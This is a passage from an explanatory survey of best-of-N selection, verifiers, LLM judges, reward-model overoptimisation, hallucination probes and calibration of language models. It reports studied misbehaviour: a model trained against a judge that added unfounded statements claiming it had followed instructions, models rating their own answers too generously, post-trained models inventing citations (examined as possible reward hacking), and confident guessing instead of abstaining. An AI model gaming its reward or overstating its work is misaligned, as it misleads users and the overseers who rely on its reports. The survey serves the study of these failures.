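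*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) measures how much of the possible gain real scorers achieve. The paper's own scorer, ReVeR, writes criteria for the prompt and then assesses each response against them, running short programs to check things like word limits. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed on two benchmarks when the scorers chose among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B.

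| Benchmark | One response | Best other scorer | ReVeR | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 75.3 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| MulDimIF | 49.2 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 69.5 |

ReVeR got 67% of the possible gain on IFEval and 55% on MulDimIF, while the best other scorer got 41% and 30%. With four candidates, ReVeR did better than every other scorer did with 16. Its advantage may be smaller on tasks where a program can check less of the response.

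### Verifiers that check the reasoning

For problems with a right answer, a verifier can check correctness directly. The earliest verifiers scored whole solutions. Agrawal and colleagues cite Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 work on these, and Lightman and colleagues' later work on scoring each step separately. Step scores can expose a single bad step in an otherwise convincing solution. If a solution's four steps score 0.99, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.97, an operator who ranks solutions by their lowest step score will put it near the bottom.

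Newer verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and some run code. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Agentic Verifier, which checks each solution twice. The forward check divides the solution into steps and tests whether each follows from the ones before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether the problem's conditions support it. Each check can run up to three short Python programs and ends with "true" or "false". The software averages the two probabilities of "true" for each solution and selects the solution with the highest average.

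All the scorers in the comparison chose from the same pool of solutions generated by Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems for which the selected solution was correct.

| Scorer | Method | 32 candidates | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | scores each step | 36.0 | 31.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | writes a verdict | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scores the whole solution | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 |
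| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | scores each step | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | reasons, then gives a verdict | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Agentic Verifier (4B) | reasons and runs code | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 |

Separate figures in the paper imply that about 47% of the model's first solutions were right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct therefore gained only a few points over taking the first solution, and quadrupling the number of candidates didn't help. EurusPRM-Stage2 did worse than a random choice, even though it scores individual steps, as the much better Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does. The type of scorer therefore matters less than how well it tells right from wrong on this kind of problem.

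Running code explains only part of Agentic Verifier's success, since its score still rose from 73.2% to 77.4% without code. It uses about 8,300 tokens per candidate, compared with 2,600 for the Qwen3-4B model it started from, so checking 128 candidates would take over a million tokens per question. On the easier GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did better (95.4% against 93.3% with 128 candidates), so a verifier that uses this many tokens makes sense mainly for hard problems.

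An operator could instead use the same computation for voting. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to, and compared it with a vote among eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers that the verifier certified were right (88%), compared with 29 of the 35 that voting accepted (83%). With so few problems, that difference could easily be due to chance.

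### Why a model should not check its own answers

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the checker has to be a different model from the one that wrote the answers. If all four samples agreed, they accepted that answer without a check. Otherwise, a stronger model received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and chose one. When this checker reasoned freely, it beat majority voting by 5.6 points on GSM8K, 9.6 on MATH-500 and 12.7 on JEEBench, most of the gain possible with a perfect selector.

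In another version, the checker had to quote the facts that each solution relied on and mark whether its conditions held. This gained less (5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points). When the model that had written the answers filled in the same form, accuracy fell 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below majority voting. Models approved their own solutions about ten times as often as the independent checker did.

The gains may be slightly overstated, because about half the test problems were altered ones that the researchers kept only if the checker had solved them. On the original problems alone, the structured check gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. An operator with access to a stronger model could also have it answer the question directly, so checking makes most sense when it costs clearly less than a direct answer from that model.

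A vote is evidence too, and a checker needs stronger evidence to overrule it. Agrawal and colleagues express this with odds. Let ρ be the odds that an answer with a given number of votes is right, and let Λ be how many times more likely the checker's finding is for a right answer than for a wrong one. The checker should overrule the majority only if

Λ > ρ(majority answer) / ρ(minority answer)

Suppose an answer with three of the four votes is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). Then Λ must exceed 16 to justify choosing the one-vote answer. A checker that approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a Λ of 4.5, so its approval alone isn't enough, though it might be in a closer vote.

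*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) tested replacing one vote when the leading answer among seven samples was at most two votes ahead. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points when the replacement was a strong verifier's own answer, and by 4.5 points when it was another sample from the original model. An operator can therefore reserve the verifier, which is expensive to run, for close votes.

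### Judges that favour position, length or style

A language model that compares two responses may favour one because of its position. The usual precaution is to run the comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Scoring each response separately, as ReVeR does, removes the problem.

Neither precaution helps with a judge that scores longer answers higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Selecting by its scores then favours padded answers. They had seen models trained against such scores write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

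Judges can also miscount. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asks for college advice that contains the letter "p" at least 15 times. One response contains it 16 times and the other 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and chose the right response in all six runs. A judge called Rubric-ARM, which compares responses by reading them, chose the wrong one in all three runs with each order, so swapping the order would not have exposed the mistake.

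Confident wording can also mislead a judge. Liu and Wang trained a model using Rubric-ARM's verdicts as the reward. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after correction for style. Its average score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. The trained model added a statement that it had followed the instructions to 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, while the original model did so once. Choosing from a fixed set of responses can't train a model to add such statements, but the judge can still favour responses that contain them.

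### Selecting for safety

An operator can use the same methods to avoid harmful responses, for example by running a guard model on every candidate and choosing the best of those that pass. Suppose 1% of the responses to some prompt are unsafe, and the guard catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. With one candidate, the guard blocks 5.75% of responses, most of them harmless. With a second candidate to fall back on, the user gets no answer only 0.33% of the time, assuming the guard's errors are independent. In both cases, about 0.2% of delivered responses are unsafe.

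Choosing among several candidates directly reduces unnecessary refusals. The operator can then make the guard stricter, which improves safety. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because a guard that wrongly flags one answer about poisons will probably flag the next one too. A successful jailbreak can make every candidate harmful, so the software must also be able to withhold them all.

How the system combines safety with quality matters as well. If it adds the two scores, a very helpful response can make up for being dangerous. ReVeR uses a stricter formula, with mandatory rules that score 0 or 1 and quality criteria that score 0 to 100:

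score = number of rules met + (sum of quality scores) / (101 × number of quality criteria)

The quality part is always less than 1, so high quality can't make up for breaking a rule. With one quality criterion, a response that meets three rules and scores 20 for quality gets a total of 3.20, while one that meets two rules and scores 100 gets 2.99. But all rules count equally, so a dangerous response that meets every formatting rule can beat a safe one that breaks two formatting rules. A safety requirement should therefore be a separate test that every candidate must pass.

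### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Some systems generate one answer after another until a verifier accepts one. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 41 accepted answers (66%) are right.

The system needs about 2.4 attempts on average to get an accepted answer. Allowing a thousand attempts wouldn't raise the 66%, because the verifier is just as likely to misjudge each new answer. If the verifier accepted only 5% of wrong answers, the figure would be 89%, and if it accepted none, the figure would be 100%. A formal proof checker comes close to accepting none, but most tasks have no such tool.

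In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that this limit matters in programming. They generated at least 200 solutions per task with each of several models on the HumanEval benchmark and used its standard unit tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger set of tests on the solutions that passed. Weaker models had more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set, for example because the code could not handle an empty list. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

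In practice, answers that pass after many attempts are also less reliable than those that pass early. A system usually solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the tasks that remain after 50 attempts are hard. If only 2% of the answers to a hard task are correct, then 8% of the answers accepted by the verifier from the example above would be correct.

If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, an operator should stop generating new attempts early. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses c points. Delivering an accepted answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). When c is 4, that threshold is 80%, and the example's 66% falls short. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with this penalty, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. The models date from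 2024 or earlier. Stronger ones would produce fewer wrong answers, but an imperfect verifier would still limit the benefit of repeated attempts.

### When a higher score means a worse response

Best-of-N can do more harm than repeated attempts with a fixed verifier, because increasing N can lower the quality of the selected response. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters, who would have cost too much for so many responses. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and used them to select responses. As N grew, the gold score of the selected responses first rose and then fell.

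They described the curve in terms of how far selection moves the responses away from what the model normally writes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of responses:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Gao and colleagues treat this value as exact, which it is if every response gets a different score and no single response has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same response has a divergence of zero however many copies the operator compares.

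With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Here is the curve for made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| N | KL divergence | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

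In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 candidates. The researchers chose their formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to fit a newer formula, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Neither study used people as the final judges, so the results don't measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and human ones.

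High scores can mislead because a score is effectively true quality plus an error, and the response with the highest score probably has a large positive error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. Even so, the expected quality of the chosen response rises with the number of candidates, N.

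Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse at the extremes. Suppose one response in 1,000 has some odd feature that the reward model wrongly gives a huge score. With four candidates, the chance that at least one has this feature is 0.4%. With 1,000 candidates it is 63%, and a response with the feature will then be selected. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Whether or Where?*. If very large errors are common enough, the quality of the selected response eventually falls back to that of an average one as the number of candidates grows. It can fall below average if the errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones.

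### Which remedies work

An operator can score each candidate with several reward models and average the scores. If three models give one response 9, 3 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 7, the first response scores higher on the first model, but the second has the higher average. Averaging corrects errors that the models don't share, but it doesn't help if all of them learned the same preference for long answers. In 2023 papers cited by Gui and colleagues, Coste and colleagues report that such ensembles help, and Eisenstein and colleagues report that they reduce the problem without eliminating it.

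Soft selection instead picks a candidate at random, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. In a common version, the chance of picking candidate i is proportional to e^(β × score). With scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0 and a β of 2, the chances are 59%, 40% and 1%. This keeps one inflated score from deciding the outcome. But a small β gives useful score differences little effect, and a large one makes the method nearly the same as best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried soft selection on robot-control models, with 75 candidates and a scorer that combined safety with task success. Soft selection helped modestly, but no single β was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

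Pessimistic selection lowers a response's score when that score is uncertain. If one response scores 8 with an uncertainty of 3 and another scores 7 with an uncertainty of 1, subtracting the uncertainty reverses their order. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that a well-chosen penalty can beat best-of-N in a simplified mathematical setting. Estimating the uncertainty is the hard part in practice, since a reward model's scores may be least accurate for responses unlike any in its training data.

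The simplest remedy is to limit N. In October 2026, Gui and colleagues developed an audit for setting this limit. They point out that at N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model can rank responses well on average and still rank the top-scoring ones badly. The audit takes responses already marked right or wrong and compares the share of right answers in the top-scoring eighth with the share among all responses. If the top eighth does worse, the audit sets a limit on N using half of the data and tests it on the other half.

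Gui and colleagues ran the audit on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 candidates per prompt. Only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task failed, all of them in programming. Using Starling-7B or InternLM2-7B to choose among 32 programs, instead of picking one at random, lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points. Even Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters, lowered it by 7.6 points.

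On the six failing combinations, the audit's limits and soft selection each raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always choosing among 32 candidates. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as the audit did. The audit's main advantage is that it shows which values of N are risky, but only up to the number of candidates in the test. Over-optimisation may not be a problem for an operator who uses a modest N and a good reward model, but a small labelled sample from the actual task is worth collecting before increasing N.

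Operators should keep old failures in that sample, because a test on fresh responses can become misleading as the main model improves. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied a verifier that checks whether maths answers are in the required format. After further training, the main model used the right format 98% of the time, and nearly all its failures were correctly formatted but wrong answers. The verifier's AUROC for predicting overall success fell from 92% to 51%, although it still detected 99.5% of badly formatted answers. An operator who saw only the falling score might retrain the verifier on recent responses, which contain almost no formatting errors. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each verifier on the kind of failure it is meant to catch and keeping examples of those failures in its training data.

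## Estimating confidence from a single response

Voting and best-of-N multiply the compute needed for an answer by the number of candidates. An operator who generates only one response can still estimate how likely it is to be right. The estimate can use the response's token probabilities, the model's own assessment of the response, or the activations the model computed while writing it.

### Token probabilities

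The probability of a whole response falls with every token, so it mostly reflects length. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logprobs. For a response of n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

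Perplexity depends on wording as well as facts. Suppose a ten-token response contains a wrong year, to which the model assigned a probability of 20%, and the other nine tokens had 95% each. Its perplexity is 1.23. A second response gives the right year, but the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways, so three tokens had 40% each and the other seven, including the year, had 99%. Its perplexity is 1.33, so a check that flags high perplexity would flag the correct response first.

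Errors are also harder to detect from perplexity in longer responses. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, its perplexity is 1.05. Lowering one token's probability to 20% raises the perplexity only to 1.07.

The wording problem arises because a model splits probability among different phrasings of the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer to a question about the first president. When a model picks from lettered options, each answer is a single token, so its probability is not split among phrasings. In that format, the probabilities from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched its accuracy well on a wide range of questions.

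An operator can reduce the problem by scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and perplexity separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 90%.

That still leaves errors to which the model gives a high probability. The questions in TruthfulQA invite common misconceptions, which can be very predictable text because people often repeat them. On these questions, *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) measured an AUROC of 56% for the perplexity of a small Llama model, barely better than chance.

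### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest self-report is a percentage that the model writes next to its answer. This works with any model, including those that return no logprobs. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the percentage is just more generated text, and that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often its own answers are right. This is a good reason to test the percentages before relying on them. The results below show that they are quite accurate for some models and nearly useless for others.

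Kadavath and colleagues tested a different kind of self-report, which they call P(True). The software puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, has the model judge whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probabilities of the two letters. The check requires one short prompt and largely avoids the problem of probability being split between phrasings, since "Washington" and "George Washington" should both count as true. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran the check with the letters in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one letter.

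In the 2022 tests, which covered trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school maths and programming, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the average answer. But when the prompt contained no worked examples, most of the probabilities were close to 50% whether or not the answer was right. Adding 20 examples helped, mainly by making the probabilities match actual accuracy more closely and less by ranking right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

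The researchers suspect that models rate their own answers too generously, as Agrawal and colleagues also found.

### Probes for invented names and dates

An activation probe estimates confidence from a language model's internal activations, without prompting the model for a confidence score. One early example is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. They ran statements labelled true or false through a language model, recorded its activations, and trained a small neural network to predict the labels from them. On topics left out of the training data, the network classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

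Those were short statements with one label each. A long response may put a correct date and an invented name in the same sentence, so Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every token. They had models write detailed answers about subjects such as famous people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The team counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so the label means "no support found" and will include some obscure but true details.

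Each token's score is a weighted sum of activations, converted to a probability. Anthropic's probe for harmful content computes its scores the same way, but here the activations come from only one layer, near the end of the model. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it.

Training has to allow for the fact that the error may sit in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of this phrase 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A loss that expects a high score on every token would be 7.01, although the probe has found the mistake. A loss that looks only at the highest score would be 0.11. The researchers combined the two:

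L = (1 − ω) × Σ w_i × BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ BCE(y_s, highest p_i in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over the marked phrases s. The probe's score for token i is p_i, and the labels y are 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is 10 inside a marked phrase and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside the marked phrases. As in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later focuses on the most informative one.

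This probe had an AUROC of 87% on long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 71% for perplexity. A version with small trained additions to the main model's layers reached 90%. Such additions can change what the model writes, but in tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a penalty for departing from the original model kept the text almost unchanged, with an AUROC of 89%.

This is much better than perplexity but still not good enough to act on automatically. With the threshold set to flag 10% of supported names and dates, the better probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. If a response had 50 names and dates, five of them invented, the probe would on average flag 3.6 of the invented ones and 4.5 of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues say the probes aren't reliable enough for production. When they used the probes to stop doubtful answers, they could only reduce errors meaningfully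 by also stopping about half of the correct answers.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the team planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, its labelling method found 81% of the planted errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors.

The probes also miss errors in how real things are related, such as crediting a scientist with a prize that went to someone else. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 10 points lower on long responses than probes trained on long responses.

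A probe attached to one model worked almost as well on text from a different model as that model's own probe did, usually within 2 to 4 points of AUROC. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from how a model processes a doubtful claim, rather than from uncertainty specific to the model that wrote it. A business that uses a closed model could pass its responses through an open model with a probe attached, though it would have to pay for the extra run. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognise the larger model's errors.

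Researchers can train probes on other targets too, such as semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be poorly calibrated, so that answers with 90% confidence are right much less or much more than 90% of the time. It can also rank answers badly, with wrong answers scoring as high as right ones.

Take 100 answers. The model gives 60 of them 90% confidence, and 70% of these are right. It gives the other 40 answers 60% confidence, and 55% of these are right. The expected calibration error, which the section on guard models introduced, is the average gap weighted by the number of answers:

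ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

The confidence scores also rank answers poorly. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% of the time, counting ties as half.

If we replace 90% with 70% and 60% with 55%, the calibration error falls to zero, but the ranking is as poor as before. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 64% would also have zero calibration error, since 64 of the 100 answers are right, but its scores would not help us find the wrong ones.

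The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

| Confidence given | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.14 | 58% | 0.250 |
| 70% or 55% | 0 | 58% | 0.225 |
| 64% for every answer | 0 | 50% | 0.230 |

Whether confidence scores must be calibrated or only rank answers well depends on how they are used. An operator who has people check the least certain tenth of all answers needs only a good ranking. The rule from the previous section, to deliver an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), requires calibrated probabilities.

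### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling, which helped correct overconfident guard models, also works on this example. Dividing the logits by 2.5 lowers a confidence of 90% to 71% and one of 60% to 54%, and the calibration error drops from 0.14 to less than 0.01. The AUROC stays at 58% because scaling doesn't change the answers' ranking by confidence.

For a single true-or-false score, temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50%. If answers with 90% confidence were right only 40% of the time, no temperature would fix that. Platt scaling could, because it adds a constant to the logit as well as multiplying it. For Badu's detector, which uses changes in a model's activations from layer to layer, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.031.

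Both methods assume that future questions will resemble the ones used for the adjustment. If a model is overconfident about case law and underconfident about arithmetic, a single correction will make its confidence scores worse for one of them. Moon adjusted the P(True) scores of several open models on one set of trivia questions and then applied them to another, PopQA, which ranges from famous subjects to obscure ones. Answering only if the adjusted score exceeded 75% did worse than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

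### How post-training changes calibration

A model that has only learned to predict text tends to be well calibrated on its tokens. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if raising or lowering a whole group of probabilities would bring them closer to the actual frequencies, it would also reduce the training loss, so training should already have made the change. Later training rewards responses that people or graders prefer, and no longer pushes the probabilities toward the actual frequencies.

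In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before reinforcement learning to 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect a year earlier in a model trained on human feedback. But dividing that model's logits by 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three tests, so in that case training had mostly made the logits too large without destroying the information in them.

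The effect also appears in newer open models. Moon compared successive training stages of four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, by 9.3 percentage points compared with the previous stage. The four families share much of their training data and methods, so these results are weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be.

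Token probabilities are hard to get for the leading commercial models, so researchers mostly have to study the confidence percentages these models state in their responses. The GPT-4 report measured token probabilities instead, so its results can't be combined with those for stated percentages into a single trend.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

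The paper treats these scores as a measure of calibration, but they also reflect accuracy. A model that always reported 100% confidence and answered 90% of the questions correctly would score 0.100 and beat all 15. Comparing GPT-5's scores at different reasoning efforts is more informative because only the amount of reasoning changed. Its score improved from 0.141 with low effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but high effort brought no further gain (0.121).

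On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models tested. An average like this can hide whether high confidence is trustworthy, which is what an operator most needs to know. At the highest confidence level, the error was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

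Calibration still differed widely between companies' models in September 2026. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. For someone filtering GPT-5.6-sol's answers, a worse problem than the 16-point gap was that nearly all of them had a stated confidence of 90% or more, so a threshold could separate few of them.

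### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose a two-part explanation for confident errors. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives to be wrong.

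"Calibrated" here describes the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states. A model that has never seen a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so sampling usually picks a wrong one. If later training trains it to write "I don't know" instead, its output matches the training text less closely, but its stated confidence can become more accurate.

The second part covers why later training doesn't remove these errors. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave some but might still rank such a reply below a passable answer with errors. Developers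 choose methods and models by these scores, so they may unintentionally select for guessing.

The incentive to guess is stronger on multiple-choice tests than on open questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that even a random guess has a positive expected score in multiple choice. With four options, it scores a quarter of a point on average. On an open question, a guess is worth little unless the model has at least some idea of the answer.

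The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. With a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

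Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects the choice of a method. They had four frontier models answer 4,326 factual questions, once normally and once with a simple safeguard that generated two answers and abstained if they disagreed. These are the approximate results for GPT-5, worked out from its published scores:

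| | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 49% | 44% | 5% |
| With the safeguard | 42% | 14% | 28% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the system lower with the safeguard than without it. The same happened with the other three models. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models, whether or not the rule penalized errors.

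### Objections to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that incentives are the main cause. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, always computes a next token and has no built-in way to withhold one. Its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than contact with the world. They conclude that rewards can change how a model expresses itself but can't enable it to notice that it lacks a fact, which they say only an outside check can do. They report that their own check, which compares claims with a structured database, stopped every false answer in their tests.

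OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* takes the opposite view, that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can write "I don't know" like any other sequence of tokens, but it needs usable information about when to do so. The results for P(True) and for activation probes show that models have some of this information, though it is far from complete. The claim that incentives can never help is therefore too strong. The case for outside checks is better, but checking a response against a database can confirm only the information the database contains.

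A more practical objection is that models may not follow a stated scoring rule. Moon tested 12 small open models and found that they hardly did. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated how likely the answer was to be right, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the only reason.

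The larger models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the rule reveals overconfidence but doesn't correct it. It could still change how developers train later models, which is the proposal's main aim, but neither study tested that.

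There is also little direct evidence that rewards caused the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for such evidence in invented references, using 900 questions and open models at successive stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations increased the rate sharply in the post-trained models, and a scorer based only on surface features rated their output higher 86% of the time, mostly because it contained more citations. These results fit the incentive theory. But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise the rate most where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it did not. A model that had simply learned to follow instructions would also produce citations on request, real or not. Settling the question would require changing the reward during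 training and comparing the results.

Developers have incentives beyond benchmarks to build models that guess. In an essay on ScienceAlert, Xing argues that users want confident answers and that working out whether a model is certain takes extra computation. The computation argument is weaker for the methods in this section, since a simple probe adds almost none. The argument about users is harder to answer, because a company whose assistant often says "I don't know" may lose customers to one whose assistant guesses, whatever the leaderboards reward.

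### Training models to give better estimates

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and its reward is −(q − y)², the negative of the Brier score for that answer. If its true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p × (1 − p)

which is highest when q equals p. Used alone, this reward has a loophole, because a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Adding one point for a right answer closes it. With honest confidence, the expected reward is then p², so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability. Damani and colleagues trained models with this combined reward in 2025 and reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

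Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They generated 30 answers to each training question, and if 20 were right, the target was in effect two-thirds. An operator could use such an estimate to send a hard question to a stronger model before generating an answer.

When the model was trained on trivia, its estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 86%. They carried over poorly to some other tasks, with an AUROC of 61% for predicting the last word of a passage and 62% for school maths. Training on four kinds of task raised these figures to 85% and 75%, even though school maths was not one of the four. On the maths problems, however, the extra training data made the model overconfident instead of underconfident.

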